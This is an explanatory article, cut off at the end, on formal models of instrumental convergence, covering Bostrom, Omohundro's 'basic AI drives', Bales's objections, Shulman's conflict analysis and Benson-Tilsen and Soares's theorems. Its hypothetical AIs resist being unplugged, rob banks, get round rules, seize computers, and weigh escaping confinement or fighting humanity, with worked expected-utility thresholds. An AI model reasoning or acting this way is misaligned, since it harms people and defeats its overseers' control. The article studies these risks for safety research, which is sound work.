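# Formal models of why goal-directed agents acquire resources

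## What the models set out to show

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. Resources are the clearest example, since money helps both a person who wants to travel the world and one who wants to endow a library. Most writing on the hypothesis concerns advanced artificial intelligence, because a capable machine that gathered resources without limit would come into conflict with the people who already use them. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have built small mathematical models to find out under what conditions the hypothesis is true.

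A standard example comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The machine has to search through an enormous number of possible proofs, and more computers make the search faster. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts Minsky's speculation that such a machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers, even though its task doesn't mention the Earth. Other tasks also give a machine reason to acquire resources. A machine that makes paperclips needs metal and energy, and one that looks for a cure for cancer might build more laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

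Some readers find it obvious that goal-directed agents would acquire resources, and others find it absurd. Among the doubters whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, Mark Waser argued that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour, since cooperation, like resources, is useful for most goals, and the physicist Frank Tipler held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Both sides had plausible but informal arguments. To build a formal model, an author has to write down what the agent wants, what it can do and what resources its actions use up, and then derive what it does.

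### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is anything modeled as choosing actions to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. "Wanting" refers only to this ranking, not to feelings. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. For Minsky's machine, the proof is the final goal and acquiring computers is an instrumental one. An instrumental goal is convergent when agents with widely different final goals share it.

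A resource is anything that makes further actions available to whoever has it, such as energy, money, matter or computing power. This definition is deliberately broad. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the actions open to an agent depend on the resources it has allotted to a place, so a technique for turning ore into steel is a resource, just as the ore is. A strategy is a full plan of the agent's actions and, in models that include resources, of how it allots them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses decision trees, which branch at each choice and each chance event. A strategy in such a tree specifies what the agent does at every choice point, including points it may never reach.

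The models represent the agent's ranking of outcomes as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions seldom have certain outcomes, so the agent compares them by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that Minsky's machine assigns utility 1 to finding the proof and 0 to not finding it. If it starts searching at once on the computer it has, its chance of success is 30%, so the expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. It could instead first try to take over the computers in the building next door. The attempt has a 90% chance of working, which would raise the chance of finding the proof to 60%. If it fails, the lost time reduces that chance to 20%. The expected utility of this strategy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. An agent that maximises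 expected utility will therefore try to take over the computers, although its utility function has no term for computers. The expected utilities would be the same if the machine were looking for a new drug by simulation with the same probabilities.

Tarsney calls the assumption that agents maximise expected utility a substantive one. It is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so it leaves the agent's final goal open, but it fixes how the agent chooses actions to pursue that goal. A common defence of the assumption is that agents who violate it expose themselves to sure losses, so any process that selects for performance would eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence but adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field.

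### Bostrom's thesis

Most later authors discuss the version of the hypothesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are survival, protecting one's final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, yet nobody would call that a drive.

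The range of goals matters because of a second thesis in the same paper, the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer cannot infer from a machine's intelligence that its goal is sensible, since a highly intelligent machine might have the goal of counting grains of sand. The observer could still predict the machine's behaviour by knowing what goal its designers had managed to build in or, if it were a copy of a human mind, by knowing the human. An observer who knew neither could use convergence to make a prediction.

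The prediction is coarse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to playing against a far stronger chess program, where the human player can be very confident about who will win without being able to predict the program's next move.

Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources after it has enough to run comfortably, even if it has no rivals to impress. Status explains much of why people accumulate wealth well beyond their needs, but he argues that the value of resources also depends on the available technology. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computation, spare copies of its own systems and defences. Acquiring resources would also take little effort, because a single self-reproducing space probe could start an expansion that largely sustains itself.

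He then takes two goals that look modest. An agent that cares only about its small home region would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to calculate better uses of the region and to fortify it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, spend further resources on checking the count repeatedly. Each check would add less than the one before, but a maximiser would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The argument depends heavily on this condition, since the agent would eventually stop if checking slightly reduced its utility or if it placed even a small value on anything else.

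Bostrom allows that some agents might not expand. An agent without efficient technology may use up more resources than it gains, and one that arrives late may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. He also concedes that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands.

### Three claims of rising strength

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference, from what would be useful to what agents will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the two halves apart and adds a further claim. He states all three for instrumental values in general; for resources they come to this:

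1. Goal Realization: having more resources would raise the chance of achieving the final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to go after resources.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to go after resources so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

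Thorstad uses himself as an example of how an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, distinguishes the value of power as a means from the prediction that superintelligent agents will pursue it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts his distinction.

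The theorem-proving machine illustrates the difference between finding a resource useful and pursuing it. Suppose the machine also values leaving other people's computers alone, so that its utility falls by 0.4 in every outcome where it has tried to take them. The takeover strategy is then worth 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.16, less than the 0.30 it gets by staying at home. The extra computers are as useful for the proof as before, but the machine doesn't try to take them. Any penalty below 0.26 would leave the takeover ahead. These models can therefore treat scruples as an ordinary part of the utility function, and whether an agent pursues a useful resource depends on how large the penalty is compared with the gain.

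Agents can pursue resources to different degrees. Thorstad observes that most people pursue money, fewer would do so if it greatly harmed others, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. He says this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, whatever their chances of achieving it. Bostrom argues in the other direction that as acquiring more resources comes to require almost no probes or energy, an agent needs only a slight reason to acquire them. But his argument leaves out what the agent itself might dislike about the result. The comparison with people has force only for agents that dislike roughly what people dislike. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that machines must be like that, but not a reason to think that the machines people actually build won't be.

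The strongest claim matters because of how authors use the thesis. Thorstad's target is an argument by Joe Carlsmith that runs from the feasibility of powerful artificial agents, through the difficulty of giving them the right goals, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. If agents gathered only a moderate amount of something useful, that would not support the argument. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), uses the term "premise shifting" for cases in which a theorem establishes a different, often weaker, claim than the argument needs. According to Tarsney, even if systems tend to seek power by default, the argument also requires that developers cannot be very confident before release that they have trained the tendency out, and that a system with superhuman abilities and an instrumental interest in power would endanger humanity.

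### What a toy model can establish

A toy model, such as the example of the machine and the building next door, is a description deliberately simplified so that one can work out everything that follows from it. The original version of the example, without the scruple, gives a general result once the probability of a successful takeover becomes a variable, *p*. The expected utility of the attempt is 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.4*p*, which exceeds 0.30 whenever *p* is greater than 0.25. Anyone who accepts the set-up has to accept this threshold, but the algebra doesn't establish whether a real machine would ever have a better than one-in-four chance of success.

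A proof of this kind shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. It still narrows the disagreement, because a critic who expects the machine to leave its neighbours alone must reject a specific assumption: the odds, the size of the gain, the machine's lack of the scruple, or the idea that it maximises anything. A toy model can also disprove a general claim. In the version with the scruple, the agent declines useful resources, so it is false that every maximiser takes whatever would help it. This counterexample does not disprove the claim about most agents. Assessing that claim requires some way of counting possible goals, and the choice of method can decide the answer.

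Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy and expect them to look trivial to readers who already agree with Omohundro. They say that the intuitions are correct "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality." They also acknowledge that maximising expected utility exactly is intractable in any realistic environment. Working systems have to approximate, and the model is not suited to showing when such a system would start to strip a region of its resources.

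Tarsney adds that a theorem that depends on one particular kind of goal or environment can give Bostrom's thesis only limited support, because the thesis concerns a wide range of goals and situations. The obvious remedy is to build models on different assumptions and see whether the result still holds. Agreement among these models is stronger evidence than a single proof, but it doesn't test any assumption they all share.

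In 2008 Omohundro argued informally, starting from rational economic behaviour, that goal-directed agents acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned this argument into the regional model, in which an agent moves resources between separate parts of a universe. Their example is the Bit Universe, where the agent burns bits for energy or uses energy to flip them. The economist Joshua Gans used a jungle economy, where there are no property rights or trade and stronger agents take goods from weaker ones. Alexander Turner and colleagues built a Markov model in which an agent moves between states that carry rewards. Gallow and Tarsney each modelled agents whose final goals are unknown to the person predicting their behaviour.

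## Omohundro's argument from rational economic behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals looked harmless. He based this argument on microeconomics, which models a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. He restated the argument in 2012 and 2013.

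### The chess robot

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose utility function counts the games of chess it wins against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through what such a robot would do. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons. Nothing in the utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so the robot would do either if that led to more wins. Most matter and energy is beyond the Earth, so over a long enough period the robot would look for resources there too. Omohundro told the Singularity Summit in 2007 that a chess machine would want to build a spaceship.

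This robot is very different from an ordinary chess program, which searches only positions on a board, so its plans never involve a plug or a bank. The robot needs a model of the wider world, including itself, and some means of acting on it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro considers only systems that pursue their goals by acting in the world. He was talking about what such systems would do once they became powerful enough, although Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes the paper to be about AIs of the kind that already existed. Omohundro encouraged that reading when he told the conference that his claim covered every system its speakers had discussed.

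### The argument in five steps

The paper and its restatements contain this chain of reasoning:

1. A capable system with a goal will improve its own software and hardware, because a better algorithm helps with the goal from then on. Omohundro argues for this.
2. As it improves itself, the system comes to act on a utility function and to maximise expected utility. He argues for this at greatest length.
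3. For almost any goal, more resources let the system achieve more. He largely assumes this, on the ground that every action uses physical resources.
4. The system therefore acts to acquire resources, unless something in its utility function outweighs the gain. This follows from steps 2 and 3 if the resources are worth more than it costs to get them, which he assumes.
5. It acquires them sooner rather than later, because it can use them for longer and can keep rivals from using them first. He argues for this briefly.

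The first step, that a system will want to improve itself, holds for a system that can foresee the effects of changing itself and whose goal reaches far into the future. A robot that cared only about its current game would gain nothing from spending a month improving its code. If a system stands to gain from self-improvement, Omohundro expects attempts to forbid it to fail, because the system would treat the ban as an obstacle and might, for instance, build a second system to run the forbidden computations.

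### Why a self-improving system might maximise expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s. They listed axioms that a rational agent's preferences should satisfy and proved that any agent whose preferences do so acts as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro recognised that an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey any such axioms, so he recast the argument in terms of what the AI would lose by violating them. He calls a feature of a system a vulnerability if it uses up resources with no benefit by the system's own standards.

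Circular preferences are the simplest case. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each drive costs £10 and the person thinks each move is worth the price, three drives bring them back to where they started with £30 less, and nothing stops them from repeating the trip.

Inconsistent probabilities lead to similar losses. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and also a 60% chance of landing tails. It will pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and the same for one that pays £1 on tails. A bookmaker who sells it both at 60p collects £1.20 and pays out £1, however the coin lands. Omohundro's theorem is that a system with no such vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

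Omohundro expects economic theory to describe AI systems better than it describes people, because a self-improving system could look for its own vulnerabilities before any circumstance exposed them, and would have an incentive to repair them. Evolution leaves animals with many vulnerabilities. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only if shiny bumpers were common enough to affect how many young the birds raised.

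The second step implicitly relies on the third. A vulnerability matters to a system only if the system has some use for the resources it wastes. A system with no other use for its fuel would lose nothing, by its own standards, by driving in circles. The argument that AI systems become rational therefore assumes that they have a use for resources.

### Bales's objections

The philosopher Adam Bales examines this reasoning in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). By exploitation he means a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. Riley Harris, in a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, divides the reasoning into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three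 are false.

An agent can violate continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility, without being exploitable. Suppose an agent prefers a good holiday to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to death. Continuity requires it to accept some risk of death, perhaps a tiny one, for the better holiday. An agent that refuses every such risk violates the axiom. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of death, and the same penny to avoid a chance of one in a billion or less. The agent gets a lower risk of death for its penny, so this is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish. Bales finds arguments from sure loss for the other three axioms but none for continuity. This weakens the case for expected utility only to a limited extent, since economists have formal models of agents that do not assume continuity.

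Bales's doubts about whether AI would avoid exploitation affect Omohundro's argument more. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Firms with such boards survive fierce competition. Bales suggests that either nobody manages to exploit these preferences or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the loss.

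He thinks the same could be true of AI. A vulnerability does no harm if no one exploits it, and people can still cheat an AI with fully consistent preferences by lying to it. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could improve the system in other ways, and exact maximisation is intractable.

Bales describes another loss that arises when an AI with circular preferences designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To break the circle, it must change one of these preferences, for instance by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a worse outcome. This creates a tension in Omohundro's account, because he also argues that systems will protect their goals from change, so a system with circular preferences has reason both to repair them and to leave them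 alone.

The objection to the third claim is that calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser does not, without further assumptions, rule out any behaviour. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but it may like apples best at some times and carrots or bananas best at others, in which case it got what it wanted at every stage. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that never moves maximises a utility function that rewards staying still, and it has no reason to take a bank's money.

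Bales ends with a weaker claim, that pressure to perform well may push AI towards something like expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that it meets often and where others could exploit it. The later steps of Omohundro's argument can still hold under this weaker claim, because an agent need not maximise anything exactly to notice that more computers would help it win. In 2012 Omohundro said that his conclusions apply almost as strongly to systems with limited computing power, and he pointed to insects that evade predators without any reasoning. Insects are weak evidence, though, since natural selection favoured survival directly. The objection from the motionless robot is harder to answer because it shows how much depends on the agent's goals. Even perfect consistency would not give an agent a reason to gather resources, so that reason has to come from the third step.

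### What more resources add

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro named four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Any computation or physical action uses them. In 2012 he added that extra resources can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can leave them unused.

These points show that utility does not fall as resources grow, but the argument requires utility to rise. A robot that wants to win just one game has a satiable goal, meaning one it can fully meet, and more resources add no utility once it has won. An agent may also have to use resources to store or guard what it doesn't use. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists rarer exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also describes an AI that might destroy itself to leave everything to a stronger AI with the same goal. The phrase "almost any goal"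 in the third step allows for such cases, but Omohundro gives no way to count goals and so show how rare these cases are.

A calculation illustrates the fifth step. If a computer adds 10 wins a year and the robot expects to run for 20 years, buying the computer today adds 200 wins, 50 more than buying it in five years. The robot may still do better to wait if it expects the price of computers to fall steeply, and the argument from rivals applies only where there are rivals. Omohundro's conclusion is therefore strongest for scarce, long-lasting resources that others could claim first.

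### Drives and how to counteract them

Omohundro calls these behaviours drives, by analogy with human drives, and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." In his account, an agent can decline to follow a drive but loses something by declining, so it will follow the drive unless it has an explicit payoff for not doing so.

An agent can therefore spend its resources and still have a drive to acquire them. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 5*, a discussion of Omohundro's argument, compared this to earning money in order to spend it on a trip to Tahiti. A counterexample to the claim that agents have this drive would be a capable agent that could use more resources, has no goals against acquiring them, and could get them easily, but leaves them alone.

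Omohundro thought that designers would find it hard to counteract a drive. In 2012 he imagined giving the chess robot very low utility whenever it comes within ten feet of a cash machine. The robot would no longer rob people at the machine, but it would still have a use for their money, so it might rob them from a little further away. Adding more rules wouldn't solve this, because each rule penalizes one way of getting money without making money less useful to the robot. If the designers added a rule against stealing money, it might steal something else, and if they ruled out force, it might hire somebody else to use it.

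Minsky's theorem-proving machine did not take other people's computers when it was penalised for any attempt to do so, because the penalty covered every way of taking them. A designer can get the same result with the chess robot only by describing the unwanted outcome broadly enough. Omohundro also considered goals with built-in limits on the use of resources and said that systems would still be under pressure to increase them. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this is true only if the limit leaves open some course of action whose gain exceeds the penalty.

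### Spreading resources among several uses

A robot with more computers still has to decide how to use them. According to Omohundro's resource balance principle, the best way to divide a resource is to make its marginal gain, which is what one more unit would add, equal across all its uses. He illustrates this with the space that a body gives to its heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, the body does better with a larger heart and smaller lungs.

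Suppose the chess robot has 125 processors, which it can use to search ahead during games or to study old games. With *x* processors on search and *y* on study, it expects to win 4√*x* + 2√*y* games in a season. Because of the square roots, each processor added to a task adds fewer wins than the one before. One more processor adds about 2/√*x* wins on search and about 1/√*y* on study.

If the robot puts 64 processors on search and 61 on study, it expects about 47.6 wins. Another processor would add about 0.25 wins in search but only 0.13 in study, so the robot should move processors from study to search. The two gains are equal, at about 0.2 wins, when 100 processors are on search and 25 are on study. This division gives the most expected wins, 40 from search and 10 from study, for a total of 50.

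The common marginal gain is also the most the robot should give up for another processor. At 125 processors, one more is worth about 0.2 wins wherever the robot assigns it. With 500 processors, the best split is 400 and 100, which yields 100 wins, and one more processor is worth only 0.1. Quadrupling the processors therefore doubles the wins and halves the value of adding another. That value never reaches zero in this example, so the robot keeps acquiring processors as long as it gives up less for each one than that processor is worth.

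The principle also applies to acquiring resources, since acquisition itself uses resources. A chess robot that spent all its time raiding data centres would win no games. It should acquire resources only until another hour of doing so would add no more wins over its lifetime than another hour of playing chess. A robot with a long future may not reach that point until very late, so the principle is compatible with both modest and enormous acquisition.

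### Conflict or cooperation

Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways an agent can get resources that someone else owns. Which one the agent should choose depends on how strong the owner is and how much it would lose in a fight. In his 2007 talk he described a defence in which a weaker system scrambles its energy and holds the only key. If a stronger system attacks, the weaker one throws away the key and the attacker gains nothing, so the stronger system has a reason to trade instead.

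Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) applied this kind of comparison to an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but might also fail. Shulman accepted that such an AI would have a use for human resources, but argued that it would compare the expected utility of cooperating with that of a fight it might lose. A lower chance of success therefore weakens the AI's motive for fighting.

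Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, and let *W*, *L* and *C* be the utilities it assigns to winning, losing and cooperating. It prefers to fight when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

If *W* is greater than *L*, this is the same as *p* > (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

If winning a war is worth *W* = 100 to the AI, losing is worth *L* = 0 and cooperating is worth *C* = 60, the AI fights only if it thinks its chance of winning, *p*, is above 60%. At 80%, fighting is worth 80, which is 20 more than cooperation. At 65% the advantage is only 5, and at 50% fighting is worth 10 less than cooperation, so the AI doesn't attack. If the AI's estimates are accurate, the danger to humanity drops to zero once the AI is weak enough that its chance of winning is below 60%, rather than falling smoothly from 80% to 50%. But *p* is the AI's own estimate, and an AI that overestimates its chances may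 start a war and lose.

The result also depends on how much the AI values a small but certain share. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presents joint work with Shulman that begins with a confined AI deciding whether to escape, with an estimated 80% chance of success. Suppose that a successful escape gives it 100 units of resources, failure gives it nothing, and people offer it 10 units if it stays and cooperates.

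| Utility of the AI's resources | Attempting escape | Cooperating | Attempts escape if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit, without limit | 80 | 10 | 10% |
| Square root of the number of units | 8 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 1 per unit up to 10 units, nothing after that | 8 | 10 | never |

The AI in the second row is risk-averse, so it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. It needs better odds than the AI in the first row, but it still tries to escape at 80%. The third AI has a satiable goal, which people can meet with a tenth of the resources. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with so few resources if nobody can make AI that is robustly safe. He also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and from successful aggression.

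The commitment has to be credible because the AI will discount an offer that it doesn't trust. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* models AIs as expected-utility maximisers and argues that they might still enter conflicts when another outcome would be better for everyone involved. Distrust is one possible cause. Suppose the earlier AI, which values cooperation at 60, has a 50% chance of winning a fight, so that fighting is worth 50 to it. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their side of the bargain, and that a broken bargain would leave it with nothing, cooperation is worth only 30. It attacks, even if people meant to keep their word and would also have preferred sharing to the risk of losing everything.

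## Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of separate regions

Omohundro assumed that more resources would let a system achieve more, and that they would be worth what it took to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to replace these assumptions with exact conditions. They especially wanted to know whether an agent with no preferences about the part of the universe where people live would ignore people and work elsewhere. Their model therefore divides the universe into separate regions, so that an agent can care about one region and not another. They credit the core idea of the regional model to Benya Fallenstein.

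### Regions, actions and resources

The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each of which is always in one of finitely many states. At each time step, the agent chooses one action for each region. If region *i* is in state *sᵢ* and the agent takes action *aᵢ* there, the region's next state is *Tᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *sᵢ*), where the function *Tᵢ* represents the region's laws of physics. The model is deterministic, and events in one region have no direct effect on any other.

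The regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and may hold some back. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set that went in, or contain different resources. The agent starts the next step with the resources it held back plus those the regions returned. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one available action. Every strategy ends by halting in all regions.

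Resources that the agent doesn't use carry over intact, and storing or guarding them uses up nothing. Omohundro's claim that extra resources can't make an agent worse off is therefore built into the model.

The agent's stock of resources is a set of separate items. A technology is one of these items, and the agent must allocate it along with the raw material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by making all of the agent's available actions in a distant region ineffective until it has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

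Suppose the universe consists of a workshop and a desert, and the agent's resources are charged batteries, numbered so that each is a separate item. In the workshop, the agent can use up one battery per step to make one telescope. In the desert, it can use a battery to build a solar panel. By the end of the step, the panel has recharged that battery, charged one more and worn out. The agent starts with batteries 1 and 2 and can act for three steps.

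If the agent ignores the desert, it makes two telescopes and runs out of batteries. It does better to use battery 1 on a telescope in the first step while battery 2 is in the desert. The desert returns batteries 2 and 3, which are enough for one telescope in each of the remaining steps, so the agent finishes with three telescopes.

### What the agent maximises

A strategy is feasible if the agent has the resources for it at every step. The agent's utility function gives each region's state a number and adds the numbers up:

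*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*).

The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total. If several strategies tie, the model does not specify which one the agent chooses.

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *Uᵢ* has the same value in every state of that region. In the example, each telescope in the workshop adds 1 to utility and the desert adds 0 whatever happens there. The agent is therefore indifferent to the desert and acts there only as a means to something else.

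Because utility is a sum over regions, the value of one region's state can't depend on the state of another. For example, an agent that wanted equal numbers of telescopes in two workshops wouldn't fit the model unless the workshops counted as one region.

Only the final state counts towards utility, so an agent could ruin a region and then restore it at no loss. (Thorstad restates the model with utility summed over all steps, which would make the period of ruin count.) Counting only the final state also limits how the model can represent scruples. The penalty that kept Minsky's machine away from its neighbours' computers applied to any attempt to take them, whatever the outcome. The regional model can represent such a penalty only if a region's state records what the agent did, so that "raided and repaired" differs from "never raided".

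### Null actions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define when an agent takes resources from a region by comparing the resources each action returns with those the agent allotted to that action. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ⊇ means "contains".

| Term | Definition | Example in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | An action that returns nothing new: returns ⊆ allotment | Crossing the sand, or draining a battery for no purpose |
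| Resource-preserving action | An action that returns everything it was given: returns ⊇ allotment | Building a panel, which returns the battery it used |
| Cheap lunch | A plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null | Sending in battery 2 and getting back 2 and 3 |
| Free lunch | A cheap lunch that needs no resources from outside the region | Picking up a charged battery that someone left in the sand |

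A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the rest of the universe if, at each step, it needs only resources that the strategy isn't using elsewhere. Sending battery 2 to the desert in the first step is compatible with making a telescope from battery 1, but not with a strategy that needs both batteries in the workshop at once.

A null action can still do a lot of damage, because the definitions are based on what the agent gains and the theorems built on them have no term for harm. Flattening a forest is a null action if the agent gains no resources from it, while picking up a single battery is not.

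Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain cheap lunches using solar panels, which take energy to make but later collect more than that. The formal definition is stricter than this explanation, because it requires every action to return all the resources it was given. A panel that used energy in the first step and returned it in the tenth would fail. The panels in the desert pass because each step is long enough to include both making the panels and recovering the energy. The theorems could probably still hold under a looser definition that let the agent borrow idle resources and return them before any other region needed them, since the proofs depend on the other regions never running short.

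### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and there is a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy, *b*. If *b* already includes a non-null action in region *i*, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, replacing its actions in that region with the cheap lunch gives a new strategy, *c*. The lunch uses only resources that *b* leaves free and returns them all at every step, so the agent always has at least as many resources as under *b*. It can therefore take the same actions in the other regions, and those regions end in the same states. The agent doesn't care how region *i* ends up, so *U*(*c*) = *U*(*b*), which makes *c* optimal too.

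A free lunch needs nothing from outside its region, so it is compatible with every strategy. Therefore, if a region the agent is indifferent to contains a free lunch, some optimal strategy takes resources from that region, whatever the agent's goals are elsewhere.

Theorem 1 establishes only that the agent loses nothing by taking resources. Suppose the agent in the workshop starts with four batteries instead of two. Three are enough for the three telescopes it has time to make. It can build a panel with the fourth or leave it on a shelf, and both strategies are optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the result as showing that it is very hard to rule out an agent taking resources.

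**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in region *i*, and a compatible strategy *b* for the other regions that uses the resources gained from the lunch and achieves *U*(*b*) > *u*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

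Let *d* be the strategy that combines the lunch with *b*, and let *e* be any strategy that takes only null actions in region *i*. Since *e* gains nothing from region *i*, the agent could have carried out the rest of it without that region, so the rest of it is worth at most *u*. Region *i* itself adds the same amount, *uᵢ*, whatever state it ends in. Therefore

*U*(*d*) = *U*(*b*) + *uᵢ* > *u* + *uᵢ* ≥ *U*(*e*).

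Since *d* is better than *e*, no strategy like *e* can be optimal. In the original example with two batteries, *u* is 2, because the agent can make two telescopes without the desert. With the panel it can make three, so every optimal strategy uses the desert in some way. An optimal strategy need not include the lunch in the theorem, because the agent may have a better way of getting resources from the region.

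**Theorem 3** covers the case where the agent does care about region *i*. Let Δ*uᵢ* be the difference between the highest and lowest values of *Uᵢ*, which is the most that the region's state could matter to the agent. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*uᵢ*, then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof assumes the worst case for taking resources, in which the lunch leaves the region in the state the agent likes least, while *e* leaves it in the state the agent likes most. Even then,

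*U*(*d*) ≥ *U*(*b*) + min *Uᵢ* > *u* + Δ*uᵢ* + min *Uᵢ* = *u* + max *Uᵢ* ≥ *U*(*e*).

If the agent values an unspoilt desert at 0.5 and a spoilt one at 0, it will still build the panel, because doing so gets it 3, while making two telescopes and leaving the desert alone gets it only 2.5. If it values an unspoilt desert at 1.5, leaving the desert alone gets it 3.5, so it doesn't build the panel.

The condition in Theorem 3 is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the desert is worth 1.5 when unspoilt, 1.4 with the remains of one panel in it, and 0 when panels cover it completely. The extra telescope is worth 1, which is less than the full range of 1.5, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the agent loses only 0.1 by building one panel and gains 1 from the telescope, so it ends up with 4.4 instead of 3.5. An agent can therefore care a lot about a region as a whole and still take resources from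 it when doing so does little harm each time.

### What the proofs add to Omohundro's argument

Theorem 2 proves, under explicit conditions, Omohundro's inference that agents will acquire resources if resources are useful to them. The condition *U*(*b*) > *u* assumes that resources would help, so the theorem does not prove this. Whether the condition holds depends on the goal and on what the agent can do in the other regions.

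Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret Theorem 3 as partly confirming Omohundro's thesis. They think that if some real-world actions produce more resources than they consume, and those resources make further actions possible, most agents will have a strong incentive to take those actions. The word "most" goes beyond the theorem, because each of their theorems is about a single utility function that meets certain conditions, and none shows how many utility functions meet them. Corollary 1, the result about free lunches, holds for every goal that is indifferent to the region, but it establishes only that taking resources is permissible.

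Someone who rejects the conclusion for a particular maximiser has to argue that the agent cares enough about the region, that every way of extracting its resources uses up too much, or that those resources would not improve the result elsewhere.

### Taking something and taking everything

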